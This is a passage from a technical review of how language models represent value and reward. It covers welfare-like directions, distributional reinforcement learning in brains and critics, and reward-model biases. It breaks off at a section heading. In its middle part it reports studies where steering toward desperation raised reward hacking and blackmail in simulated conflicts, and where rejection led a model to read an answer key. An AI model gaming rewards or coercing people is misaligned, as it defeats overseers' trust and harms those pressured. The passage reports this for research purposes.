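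The vectors had the same steering effects on models that had not been trained on the maze, and similar effects appeared in models that had only been pretrained. Han and colleagues conclude that the direction exists before maze training, and that the model learns during training to place maze outcomes along it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites a compatible result from a follow-up by Abdullah and colleagues. Before reinforcement learning, the direction already made up a small but reliable share of the part of the hidden state that a model can put into words, and training enlarged that share.

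Fine-tuning can reuse a direction in more than one way. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, used a base model's activations to build a vector for backtracking. The vector made the fine-tuned reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. The base model already contained the information, and fine-tuning connected it to behaviour. Han and colleagues' direction, by contrast, already influenced behaviour, and training connected new events to it. Both results, like the overlap between value neurons before and after training, suggest that fine-tuned models build on what they learned in pretraining.

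### Whether the direction forecasts reward

A value estimate has to respond before the reward arrives and rise with the amount expected. The table compares a value estimate with a prediction error and a plain record of the outcome. Its numbers are invented for a simplified maze in which Gold gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0.

| Moment | Value | Prediction error | Record of outcome |
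|---|---|---|---|
| Gold out of sight, steady 90% chance of reaching it | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing to step onto Gold, after a 90% chance | 1 | +0.1 | 1 |
| Choosing to step onto Gold, after a 10% chance | 1 | +0.9 | 1 |

The maze vectors come from the last two kinds of moments, where value and record agree. The model can already see what is on the neighbouring squares, so its choice determines the outcome. Only readings from earlier in the route could show whether the model anticipates a reward it cannot yet see.

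The axis also tracks success outside the maze. On mathematics and on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, correct answers scored higher on the reward vector and wrong answers scored higher on the punishment vector. The difference remained when Han and colleagues compared answers the model gave with similar confidence, so the axis reflects more than confidence.

For GSM8K, however, Williams notes that the prompt included the feedback "That's right" or "That's wrong", and that Han and colleagues took the reading just after it. A direction that only tracked praise and correction would pass this test at every level of confidence, because the feedback adds information beyond the model's confidence.

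It is also unclear whether the reading varies with the size of the reward. Hidden states for Path endings lie between those for Gold and Mold, which is the right order, but the three averages form more of a triangle than a line. When a reader asked whether the vectors track the total reward of a route, Han replied that this was unknown, but expected them to separate high-reward routes from low-reward ones and planned to test this.

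In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction that represents the chance of success. They generated 300 conversations in which a player edits paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the next paragraph after the player worked out the rule and subtracted Qwen3-8B's average hidden state before the player met the rule (for example, before the dash) from its average afterward. On 25 held-out rules, the resulting direction distinguished the tokens before that point from the tokens after it with an AUC above 0.95.

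The player has not yet received feedback on that paragraph, so the direction cannot be a record of praise. But the contrast is a strange way to find value. The player already knows the rule, so success is likely from the first word, and the dash should raise the value only a little. The larger change is that the player has now followed the rule. The tokens after the dash also come later in the paragraph, under both the original and held-out rules, so the direction might track position instead.

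Results on other tasks give better support. When Jiang and colleagues had Qwen solve problems from the AIME, readings fell sharply just before it corrected itself. Steering the model upwards along this direction reduced such corrections and made it more likely to say that a half-finished solution would succeed. When they asked instead whether the solution was incorrect, the effect reversed, which rules out a general bias towards "yes". These effects appear partway through an answer, but the readings predicted the model's stated confidence, with an AUC above 0.75. That does not establish that they predict actual success, since the model can be confident and wrong.

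The coding results raise the further possibility that the direction reflects how well written code looks rather than whether it will pass its tests. Jiang and colleagues compared readings for correct solutions with readings for copies damaged in four ways. Shuffling the lines lowered the reading most clearly, by 1.05 standard deviations. Shortening every variable name to a single character had the next clearest effect, at 0.69, ahead of logical bugs and syntax errors. Shorter names normally don't change how a program runs, so a forecast of whether the code will pass its tests should drop for bugs but not for shorter names. How well written the code looks could still affect the score from a reward model that judges style.

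Training can change what the direction responds to. Jiang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, to make 50 copies of Qwen each favour an arbitrary word such as "grapefruit". The favoured word had the highest reading among the four or five options in each test 21% of the time before training and 36.2% after. The reading also rose when the word appeared in ordinary sentences. Asking a model to name its variables after the favoured word made its code shorter and less commented, much as steering upwards did. The models had learned to treat a meaningless choice as a good sign, although they were never trained to predict a score.

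Supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K or ARC likewise raised readings for unseen questions from the same benchmark, but not for those from MATH-500. This is consistent with a value estimate, which should rise as the policy improves. However, the readings came from the benchmark's reference answers, and fine-tuning also makes text in that style more familiar, which could explain the rise instead.

Jiang and colleagues think their axis is related to the maze axis because steering along either one has similar effects. Their study gives the better evidence of a signal that operates before the outcome is known. Neither study compared its readings with rollout values. That comparison would show directly whether success is more likely at a reading of 0.9 of the maximum than at 0.5.

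### Value and valence

Readers could also take the word "welfare" to mean that the direction represents something like feeling good or bad. Philosophers call the pleasant or unpleasant quality of a state its valence. Functional valence is the role such states play in thought and behaviour, whether or not anyone experiences them. Han and colleagues do not claim that models experience welfare.

Value and valence can differ even in theory. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) defines an agent's happiness as the temporal-difference error. Under this definition, a model that has had a 90% chance of success for the last hundred tokens would have a high value and no happiness. Suppose a second model has a 10% chance because it has made a mistake that it will probably miss. If it finds the mistake and its chance rises to 90%, its happiness is briefly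 0.8.

Work on emotions shows why the distinction matters for behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues collected stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They computed a vector for each emotion by taking Claude Sonnet 4.5's average activation on that emotion's stories and subtracting its average on the other stories. The main dimension of these vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Jhaveri and colleagues report that steering towards desperation raised the rate of reward hacking from 5% to 70%, and the rate of blackmail in a simulated conflict from 22% to 72%.

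Low value alone probably doesn't explain the effect of steering towards desperation, because steering towards sadness, another negative emotion, lowered the blackmail rate. Steering towards happiness also lowered it. Desperation may matter because it combines a poor outlook with pressure to act. The desperation vector might also carry information about the situation, since characters in stories are usually desperate when their ordinary options have run out.

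Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same emotion vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional characters. This is another reason not to read these vectors as estimates of the model's own reward. A value estimate concerns one policy's expected return, which a sad character in a story need not lower.

Steering may also push activations in ways that ordinary text does not. Jhaveri and colleagues used a more natural method, which was to reject Gemma 3 27B's answers. This increased the frustration the model expressed and raised its rate of reading an answer key by 38 percentage points. Rejection also gives the model a practical reason to change tactics, since its honest answers have failed. But fine-tuning the model on its own narrated solutions reduced both frustration and rule-breaking even when the history of rejections stayed the same, so that history alone does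 not determine the behaviour.

### Preferences and what their spread means

*AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, 2026) measures something different again: which experiences a model says it prefers. Williams describes the method. Ren and colleagues showed a model two transcripts, laid out as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. They then fitted a scale on which each experience has a mean utility μ and a spread σ. In the standard form of this model, the probability of preferring A to B is

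Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.0 and 0.2 and the spreads are 0.6 and 0.8, the model prefers A 79% of the time. Doubling both spreads reduces this to 66%.

In twelve models, Ren and colleagues trained linear probes to predict both numbers from the last hidden state of each transcript. The probes predicted the models' choices with 82.9% accuracy, nearly as high as the 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the choices. The hidden state therefore contains this information before the model is asked to compare anything. The spread describes how much a model's preference varies, so it is not a distributional value, which describes how likely each reward is.

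The utilities are also measured after a conversation has finished. According to the Center for AI Safety, creative work and kindness raise them, while jailbreak attempts and tedious tasks lower them. A model may still be almost certain to earn full marks on a tedious task. The method doesn't require the utilities to match the grader's scores.

Choices between future tasks come closer to a forecast. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a post on research by Gilg and colleagues, describes utilities fitted to a model's choices of what to do next. The model favoured mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests, and fresh runs reproduced the utilities with a correlation of 0.94. Williams reports that steering along a direction trained to predict these utilities changed which task Gemma-3-27B chose. Steering had no effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and removing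 the direction from Gemma left its ordinary choices almost unchanged. *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a set of lecture slides, attributes the effect more to the character the model plays than to reward training. If so, there is little reason to expect these preferences to match the rewards the model received.

### Williams's objection

Williams accepts that the Han, Sofroniew and Ren groups all found internal states that vary by degrees between positive and negative and respond sensibly to circumstances. Preferences, beliefs about value and beliefs about a character's feelings would do the same. An actor, for example, can keep track of a character's pain without feeling any. Williams argues that the experiments do not distinguish valence from these alternatives, because they do not test valence's more distinctive effects.

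One such effect is motivation. Pleasant states lead an animal to seek more of whatever it is doing, and unpleasant ones lead it to stop or to dull the feeling. Ren and colleagues came closest to testing this. They let models end conversations, and the models did so more often when the predicted utility was low. Williams points out that a model could also end conversations because it has learned that certain topics are inappropriate. Nobody steered along the utility direction to see whether that alone would make a model end a conversation. Williams also finds no tests of whether models show the biases in attention, memory and judgement that moods cause in people and animals.

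Defenders of the broader notion can avoid part of this objection by making a weaker claim. Jhaveri and colleagues define functional welfare by the welfare-like behaviour that accompanies a model's sense of its progress. They ask that several measures agree and that the state predict behaviour in new settings, but they leave open whether the model feels anything. Others hold that mental states belong to the character a model produces, which would make the actor comparison misleading. Williams discusses that view without resolving it and notes that role-played desperation could do as much damage as real desperation.

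The objection is helpful for the study of reward estimates. Williams treats an appraisal of progress towards a goal as at most one cause of valence, since a calm chess player can follow a losing position without distress. An axis that tracks progress but has no other marks of feeling would be a poor candidate for valence and a better one for value.

It is still unclear whether the direction tracks the model's own success or success in the text it is reading. Suppose a user pastes in a student's solution to the primes problem that leaves out (2, 17), and asks the model to find the mistake. The student's answer is wrong, but the model's task is easy and its expected reward is high. If the reading falls at the student's omission and stays low, the direction represents failure in the text. If it stays high, or recovers once the model has identified the missing pair, the direction behaves like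 an estimate of the model's own success.

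## Whether the estimate is an average or a distribution

Suppose a policy always scores 0.5 on one prompt, and scores 0 or 1 with equal probability on another. The expected reward is 0.5 for both prompts, so an ordinary critic or value probe, which is trained only to predict the average, should give them the same estimate. A distributional estimate gives the probability of each possible reward, so it would differ between the two prompts.

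Some brain cells seem to represent the distribution of possible rewards as well as the average, and engineers have built critics that output this distribution. Neither fact shows whether an ordinary language model represents it. When the reward can only be 0 or 1, the average already determines the whole distribution.

### Learning a distribution from unequal surprises

In 2017, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced a game-playing program that predicted a probability for each of 51 possible returns instead of a single average. It still chose the action with the highest average, but it played Atari games much better than programs that predicted only the average. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, report that such methods can at least double the performance of deep learning systems, and attribute part of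 the gain to richer internal representations. A network can therefore benefit from learning a distribution even if nothing uses the spread.

Many simple learners can also represent a distribution together. Each keeps one prediction V and adjusts it after every reward by

α⁺δ if δ > 0, or α⁻δ if δ < 0,

where δ is the prediction error and α⁺ and α⁻ are the learning rates for good and bad surprises. Ordinary TD learning uses the same rate for both. The relative weight on good surprises is τ = α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻).

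A learner with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 has a τ of 0.75. If it predicts 0.75 for the gamble, a win raises the prediction by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and a loss lowers it by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. These changes cancel on average, so the learner settles there. For this gamble, every learner settles at its own τ. For the sure reward, they all settle at 0.5, because the errors at any other prediction always push it towards 0.5.

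The predictions of learners with different weights would thus spread out between 0 and 1 for the gamble and agree for the sure reward. Statisticians call the values these predictions settle at expectiles, and the expectile at τ = 0.5 is the mean. A learner that responds only to the sign of the error settles instead at a quantile, the value below which a share τ of the rewards fall.

### Dopamine cells that respond in opposite directions

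If dopamine cells carry the errors of such learners, the same reward should make some cells fire more and others fire less. Dabney and colleagues looked for this in existing recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each of 40 dopamine cells, they estimated the reversal point, the amount at which the cell's response changes from a decrease in firing to an increase.

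Standard TD learning predicts one reversal point for all cells, but some cells reversed between the two smallest amounts and others between the two largest. At 5 microlitres, 13 cells fired significantly above their baseline rate and 10 significantly below it. Noise could make identical cells look different, so Dabney and colleagues estimated each cell's reversal point separately from two halves of the trials, and the estimates correlated at 0.58. Cells with higher reversal points also tended to respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones, as the learning rule predicts.

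In a second task, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a fixed reward. If p is the chance of a reward of 1, a learner with weight τ settles where

logit V = logit p + logit τ.

At τ = 0.8, the values for the three odours are 0.31, 0.80 and 0.97, so the middle odour's value is closer to the best odour's. At τ = 0.2, they are 0.03, 0.20 and 0.69, so the middle odour's value is closer to the worst odour's. Of 31 dopamine cells, 10 were significantly optimistic (the first pattern) and 9 significantly pessimistic (the second). Chance would produce about 3 of either sort.

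Dabney and colleagues then treated each cell's reversal point and slopes in the first task as one expectile, and searched for the reward distribution that best fitted all the expectiles. The fitted distribution reproduced several peaks of the true one. The same procedure failed on simulated cells that followed ordinary TD learning.

### Objections and later experiments

Reversal points come from responses to the reward itself, so a cell could have a high reversal point without predicting anything. Cells with a limited firing range might spread their thresholds over the rewards an animal usually receives because this lets them register reward sizes precisely. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* proposes that the unequal slopes come from how each cell rescales rewards when encoding them, rather than from separate learning rates. On this account, the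 slopes can still support distributional learning.

A better test is to measure activity before the reward arrives, using cues that predict the same average reward but different spreads. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) did this in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*. Mice learned that some odours always brought 4 microlitres of water, while others brought 2 or 6 with equal chance. Two different odours signalled each distribution, so the researchers could separate a response to spread from a response to a particular smell. The mice licked equally in anticipation of both distributions, which suggests that they valued them equally.

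Lowet and colleagues recorded 13,997 neurons in the striatum, a main target of dopamine cells. Just before the reward, activity differed more between odours whose rewards had different spreads than between odours whose rewards had the same spread. A decoder trained to separate one odour with a fixed reward from one with a variable reward also worked on the other pair. After the researchers destroyed the dopamine inputs, the striatum still encoded the average reward, but its representation of the distribution became disorganised.

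The population as a whole carried the information. Fewer single neurons tracked variance than responses to individual odours alone would produce. Activity could also have followed the best possible outcome, which was 6 for the variable odours and 4 for the fixed ones, instead of the variance. The proposed model itself has one class of striatal cell represent the upper end of the distribution and another class represent the lower end.

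How dopamine would teach those cells is uncertain. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* contrasts two arrangements. In one, each class has its own prediction errors. In the other, both classes learn from the same errors but weight positive and negative ones differently. The second can produce optimistic and pessimistic values without requiring dopamine cells that make different predictions.

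Another *Nature* paper, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), studies reward delay as well as reward size, using 43 identified dopamine cells from six animals. In the underlying model, which Sousa (2024) sets out in a thesis, the cells together learn a joint distribution over the size and timing of a reward. Separate averages would lose any link between the two, such as large rewards always coming late. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025) reports that the population code predicted the animals' anticipatory behaviour, and that the cells' tuning adapted when rewards were usually delayed.

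*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similarly diverse value predictions outside the dopamine system, across single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex. These neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors, which is the theory's proposed mechanism.

The evidence that brains represent more than the average is now fairly strong, mainly because of the experiment with matched averages, but the evidence for the particular learning rule is weaker.

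### Why a reward of 0 or 1 leaves nothing to add

Most of the value estimates in language models discussed so far concern verifiable rewards of 0 or 1. For these rewards, the average V determines the whole distribution, including its variance, V(1 − V), and every quantile and expectile. If the average is 0.6, for example, the reward must be 1 in 60% of continuations and 0 in the other 40%. An experiment therefore can't compare prompts that have the same average reward but different distributions.

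The same argument applies to the mice with the 10%, 50% and 90% odours. The optimistic and pessimistic cells there represent value in a different *format*, but each cell's response could depend on the average alone. Hidden-state coordinates that rose with success probability along differently shaped curves would be equally ambiguous. They might form a distributional code, or they might just respond non-linearly to one average.

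Even when the reward is only 0 or 1, two half-finished answers with the same value can also differ in when their outcome becomes clear. Both may have a value of 0.5, but one may depend entirely on the next line while the other stays uncertain until the end. Their final rewards have the same distribution, but their future values, and therefore their next prediction errors, do not. A model that needs to decide when to check its work could use this difference.

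The average stops being enough once the reward can take three or more values. This happens in several common settings:

- **Graded scores.** If a program gives credit for each test passed, one policy may always pass 5 of 10 tests while another passes all or none. Scores from reward models also vary continuously.
- **Several rewards.** *Start Classifying* (2026) includes a tool-use task in which, by the paper's formula, a correct answer earns 1, or 2 if the exchange lasts more than two turns. The paper intends wrong answers to earn nothing. A policy that is always right in two turns averages 1, and so does one that is right half the time in longer exchanges.
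- **Penalties that grow with the response.** Suppose the answer is certain to be right and β is 0.05. If the total log-ratio over the remaining tokens is always 10, the return after the KL penalty is 0.5. If it is 2 or 18 with equal chance, the return is 0.9 or 0.1, and the average is still 0.5.

### Spread in reward and doubt about the average

A predicted distribution can be wide because the reward varies from one continuation to the next, or because the estimate of the average is uncertain. More data reduces the uncertainty in the estimate, but not the variation in reward, which comes from the policy and the grader.

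The spread of rewards is different from uncertainty about their average. As researchers sample more continuations of the gamble, the standard error of the average reward shrinks, but the standard deviation of the rewards stays at 0.5. With the sure reward, a new critic's estimate of the average may at first be very uncertain, even though the reward never varies.

When the reward is 0 or 1, its average determines its distribution, but a hidden state could still contain information about how uncertain the estimate of that average is. A critic might assign a 50% chance of success because it has learned the policy's success rate accurately, or because it was never trained on a similar prompt. Both critics make the same forecast for the next reward, but the second should change its estimate much more after a few results. An experiment that finds "uncertainty" in hidden states therefore needs to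 establish whether it is uncertainty about the next reward or about the estimate itself.

### A critic that classifies rewards

*Start Classifying* replaces the single output of a PPO critic with 101 outputs, each the probability that the value falls in a particular narrow range between −0.1 and 1.1. It trains the critic using a method called HL-Gauss, which applies a cross-entropy loss with a narrow bell curve around each response's reward as the target. PPO uses only the average of the predicted distribution to compute advantages.

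With a reward of 0 or 1 and λ = 1, every target is a curve around 0 or 1. An ideal critic would therefore put a share V of its probability near 1 and the rest near 0, and this distribution contains no more information than V. The critic in the paper's illustrations follows this pattern, dividing its probability between the two ends early in an answer and later concentrating it near 1 for a correct response and near 0 for a wrong one. A critic doesn't need 101 outputs to represent this expected reward, so any gain from using them must come from easier learning.

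The controls test which part of the change helps. A two-output critic predicts only success or failure. "One-hot" training puts all the probability in the bin nearest the target value, and "two-hot" training splits it between the two nearest bins so that the average equals the target. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B over five mathematics competitions. Accuracy is the average over 256 attempts, and the last column is the share of problems that the policy solved at least once in those attempts. The middle column is calculated from the paper's bin settings.

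| Critic | Target for a reward of 0 or 1 | Accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | The reward itself | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| Two outputs | Success or failure | 15.5% | 45.7% |
| One-hot, 101 bins | 100% in the nearest bin | 14.9% | 43.6% |
| Two-hot, 101 bins | 92% in the nearest bin, 8% in the next | 17.6% | 45.0% |
| HL-Gauss, 101 bins | 49% in the nearest bin, 46% in its two neighbours | 18.7% | 48.1% |

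More outputs alone do not explain the gain, since the one-hot critic led to lower accuracy than the ordinary one. The two-output critic shows that cross-entropy alone does not raise average accuracy. Its predictions are also kept between 0 and 1, but here that helped only with problems that the policy rarely solves. This weakens the idea that Wang and colleagues' policies improved simply because a sigmoid kept the critic's predictions in that range.

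The case for smoothing is less clear. The one-hot and two-hot targets are almost identical, yet the policies trained with them score 2.7 points apart. Either training is very sensitive to small changes in the targets, or variation between runs is large enough to explain many of the differences in the table. HL-Gauss's score also depends on the width of the curve, and two wider settings scored 17.0% and 16.5%, both below the two-hot critic. But HL-Gauss also beat ordinary PPO on a smaller Qwen model, by 17.2% to 15.3%, and on tasks involving tools and web search.

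The critic's estimates improved too. *Start Classifying* compares them with averages over 256 continuations from partial answers to competition problems. The Brier score, a mean squared error for probabilities, was 19.4% lower for HL-Gauss. The estimates improved most where the policy was likely to fail, because the ordinary critic's predictions were much too high there.

The paper also counts it as a sign of a better critic when the average advantages for failed and successful responses are similar in size. Late in training, the ordinary critic gave failed responses an average advantage of −0.597 and successful ones +0.227, while HL-Gauss gave −0.466 and +0.458. But exact values would make the two sizes equal only when half of the responses succeed. Their prediction errors average zero, so if a share s of the responses succeeds, the average penalty divided by the average bonus is s / (1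 − s). The comparison with rollouts is therefore the better evidence.

*Start Classifying* describes the categorical output as a training aid rather than a distributional method. It accepts that an ordinary critic trained with squared error can, in principle, learn the correct value. It also says that its measurements do not prove that balanced advantages are the only cause of the policy's gains. All its experiments use Qwen models of 4 to 7 billion parameters.

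### Critics that predict quantiles and flows

Other critics are trained to predict the whole distribution of returns. *Start Classifying* cites DisPPO, which learns it by quantile regression. Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) designed DVPO for noisy rewards, such as scores from an unreliable reward model. It also predicts quantiles at every token, averaging across several output heads.

DVPO calculates advantages by applying PPO's formula to each quantile separately and then averaging the results for the policy. Averaging is linear, so the policy receives exactly the same advantages as it would from an ordinary critic whose estimates equaled the quantile averages. Here too, the distribution can help only by changing what the critic learns.

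DVPO's losses also deliberately shape the distribution. One penalises a lower tail that is more spread out than the target's and an upper tail that is less spread out. Another applies only when the predicted average is too low. These choices are meant to reduce the effect of bad noise while preserving high-value possibilities, but they make the output an unreliable guide to the rewards a policy would earn. A further loss pushes the heads to agree, which removes disagreement that might have indicated uncertainty about the average.

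After training on science questions with noisy rewards, DVPO averaged 66.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for PPO. On dialogue tasks, it scored 86.8%, compared with 85.2% for PPO and 86.3% for the model before reinforcement learning. These scores show that the method can help under noise, but they do not measure whether the predicted quantiles match the quantiles of sampled rewards.

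*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate quantiles with a flow. The critic starts from random numbers and moves each one along a learned path that depends on the hidden state. The endpoints are samples from the predicted distribution of returns, so the critic could in principle represent a distribution of any shape. The paper reports that DFPO outperforms PPO under noisy rewards on dialogue, mathematics and science tasks.

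DFPO stabilises this process with a second target, the critic's current estimate of the average, which pulls samples towards the middle. If this target had the same weight as the observed returns and no other loss applied, the critic would learn the 0-or-1 gamble as a 25% chance of 0, a 25% chance of 1 and a 50% chance of 0.5. The average would still be right, even though the gamble never returns 0.5. As with DVPO, only a comparison with many rollouts could show how accurate the spread is.

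### When the spread changes the best choice

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, provide a case in which the distribution affects the choice of tokens directly. They leave the language model's weights alone and train a smaller network to predict the rewards of its continuations. While the model writes, they multiply the probability of each possible token by

E[exp(R / η)],

where R is the reward if the original model finishes the response after that token, and η sets how strongly the method favours reward over staying close to the original model.

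With this weighting, a token that leads to a sure 0.5 gets a factor of e⁵, or about 148, at η = 0.1, the setting in most of the paper's experiments. A token that leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance gets (1 + e¹⁰) / 2, or about 11,000. The second factor is 74 times the first, although both tokens have the same average.

Preferring the gamble makes sense because the outcome depends on tokens that the model has yet to choose. Once the model enters that branch, the method can steer it towards the continuations that earn 1. In the paper's example, one branch always earns 0.1 and the other earns 1 in 5% of the original model's continuations. A method that compares averages chooses the first branch as η approaches zero, whereas Q♯ chooses the second and then steers the model to a reward of 1. If the variation came from a grader that gave the same text random scores, steering could not help, and the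 formula's value for the gamble would be too high.

With a reward of 0 or 1, the factor becomes 1 + p(e^(1/η) − 1), which depends only on p, the probability of success. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a network with a single output for mathematics, and recommend a histogram of possible rewards when the reward has no such simple form. In one comparison, cross-entropy loss gave 82.3% on GSM8K and 67.4% on MATH, while squared error gave 81.4% and 65.4%. The paper calls the cross-entropy version distributional, but both versions predict one number, so the improvement comes from the loss function.

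The same theory describes the best policy that ordinary training with a KL penalty could reach. That policy's token probabilities would depend on the spread of the reference model's rewards as well as their average. Its hidden states might still not represent the reward distribution, because the policy needs only the resulting preference between tokens.

### Looking for spread in hidden states

Training a critic to output a distribution of returns does not show that an ordinary critic represents one, let alone that a policy does. The value probes in Choi et al. and Xu et al. each output a single expected reward, so their accuracy is not evidence about whether the model also represents the spread of possible rewards. The probe in Ren et al. predicts a spread, but of preferences rather than returns.

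ZIP-RC, a method from 2025, trains a language model to use spare output units to predict a joint distribution over the final reward and the number of tokens still to come. This resembles the joint code for reward size and delay in the dopamine studies, and it helps in deciding which responses are worth finishing. But because the model is trained to make this prediction, its success does not show that the information was in the model before that training. A probe on a frozen model would test that more directly.

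A probe trained to predict the variance of a prompt's rewards could succeed by using their average, because the two are related. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and their average is m, the variance cannot exceed m(1 − m). Prompts with averages near 0 or 1 must therefore have low variance, so the average alone could predict much of the difference in variance between prompts. The probe might also use the policy's token entropy, which Choi and colleagues found to be a good predictor of success and which probably rises when responses vary more.

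The test needs prompts with the same average reward but different spreads, as in Lowet and colleagues' experiment. Coding problems with partial credit would work. Researchers could sample 256 solutions to each problem, then pair problems where every solution passes about half the tests with problems where solutions pass all or none of them about equally often. They would then need fresh samples to confirm that the averages match, because some problems with a measured average of 0.5 have a true average that is higher or lower, and a probe could detect that difference.

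The probe should work on a different type of problem from the one it was trained on, a test similar to using two odours for each distribution. It should also beat predictors that use only the prompt's wording, the response length or the token entropy. A critic trained on full distributions, such as a quantile critic, would test the method itself. If the probe cannot find spread there, failing to find it in an ordinary critic or policy is only weak evidence that it is absent.

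A stricter version would mark prompts with arbitrary labels that determine the spread of rewards. In one training run, prompts marked with a square would always earn 0.5 and prompts marked with a circle would earn 0 or 1 at random, whatever the response. A second run would swap the labels. This would rule out topic and difficulty as explanations. It would also make a positive result less likely, because ordinary training does little to teach the networks the difference between fixed and random rewards. A critic trained with squared error minimizes its loss by predicting the average, and the policy cannot improve a reward that does not depend on its response.

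Evidence that hidden states encode spread would not show that they encode a distribution, since a single coordinate for variance could separate the gamble from the sure reward. A further test could compare two gambles with the same average and variance. For example, a reward of 0.3 or 0.7 with equal chance has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, as does a reward that is 0.4 with probability 0.8 and 0.9 with probability 0.2. An optimistic learner with τ = 0.9 would settle at 0.66 for the first and 0.75 for the second. If hidden states also differ between these two gambles, they contain more than an average and a variance.

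To test whether the policy uses information about spread, researchers could let it either submit its first solution or accept a small score penalty to write a second, with the better one counting. A second attempt gains nothing on the sure prompt, but on the gamble it raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.75, before the penalty. A policy that represents only the average would have no basis for treating the two prompts differently before it writes. If the policy does use spread, steering along a direction that represents it should change how often the policy chooses a second attempt.

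## Whether the estimates follow the reward model's quirks

If a reward model scores responses higher for something unrelated to quality, an accurate forecast of its score has to include that increase. These quirks are larger and easier to find in reward models than in programs that check a final answer.

### What reward models score too high or too low

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models came from a public leaderboard and had 2 to 27 billion parameters. Those built on Llama 3 have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000.

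The highest-scoring answers mostly make sense. One 2-billion-parameter model gave high scores to "love" and "wonder", and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The lowest-scoring answers are stranger. The smaller model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words about violence, and the larger one mainly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to ordinary names for groups of people. The larger model scored "homosexuals" at −11.31, lower than every other token except a piece of code, and the smaller one scored "blacks" at −9.25. Each score is about 2.8 standard deviations below that model's average token score. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear too often in the rejected examples that reward models learn from.

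They also found a bias towards common words. After they allowed for each word's emotional tone, more frequent words still scored significantly higher in five of the ten models, and in eight when the question was about the worst thing ever. A word's frequency has no bearing on whether it answers either question, so the bias probably comes from the language models on which developers built the reward models.

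The ten reward models' scores differed considerably, even though all ten models rank high on the same leaderboard. A critic trained with one of them should therefore learn different quirks from a critic trained with another. But a critic will not learn all of its reward model's quirks, because some involve responses that rarely occur in training. For example, a policy almost never answers a question with a fragment of code, so the reward model's score for that fragment hardly ever enters training.

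### What a critic should learn from a quirk

Suppose a reward model's score is the response's quality Q plus a bonus b if the response closes with a bulleted list. Let F be 1 if there is a closing list and 0 if there is not. The score is then

R = Q + bF.

Squared error pulls the critic towards the expected score, which is the sum of two averages:

V(s) = E[Q | s] + b · P(F = 1 | s).

If the reward model gives a bonus of 0.3 for a closing list and the policy writes one 80% of the time, the bonus adds 0.24 to the value at the prompt. Once the policy has written the list, that contribution rises to 0.30, a prediction error of +0.06. If the response ends without a list, the contribution falls to zero, an error of −0.24. These errors average to zero, since 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.2 × 0.24.

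If the policy wrote lists 99% of the time, the quirk would add 0.297 to the value estimate at the prompt, and the appearance of a list would produce an error of only +0.003. A search for jumps in value when lists appear would therefore find almost nothing, even though nearly every forecast would overstate quality by about 0.3.

Reward training moves the policy in that direction. If lists have no connection with quality, the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the original odds of a list by e^(b/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is about 20, enough to raise the frequency of lists from 20% to 83%.

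The critic can register the quirk only while some responses have lists and others do not. Compare a critic that adds 0.24 to every forecast with one that adds 0.30 after a list and nothing without one. At the end of the response, the second critic's mean squared error is lower by

b² p(1 − p) = 0.09 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0144,

where p is the frequency of lists. This is a small gain. If quality is 1 or 0 with equal chance, its variance is 0.25, about 17 times as large, so a critic with limited data can reduce its loss much more by learning to forecast quality.

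The gain disappears at p = 0 and p = 1. If the policy never writes lists, the critic has no examples of the bonus to learn from, and if every response contains a list, the critic can account for the bonus exactly by adding 0.3 to every forecast, without detecting lists.

The critic's estimates can also vary with the quirk only if the text so far helps predict whether the response will trigger it. If the policy decides at random in its last paragraph whether to write a list, the best forecast stays the same until then. If the policy always writes lists for recipes and never for poems, the quirk adds 0.3 to the value of a recipe prompt and nothing to the value of a poem prompt, and the critic can learn this from the topic alone.

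Many features that reward models overrate sometimes accompany better answers. Suppose responses with lists are 0.2 better in quality on average, and the reward model adds another 0.3 just for the lists. The critic should then predict 0.5 more reward for responses with lists, and nothing in its training would let it distinguish the 0.2 that reflects quality from the 0.3 that doesn't. A critic that starts as a copy of the reward model may have the quirk before it has trained on any responses.

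### When a policy and its critic learn different things

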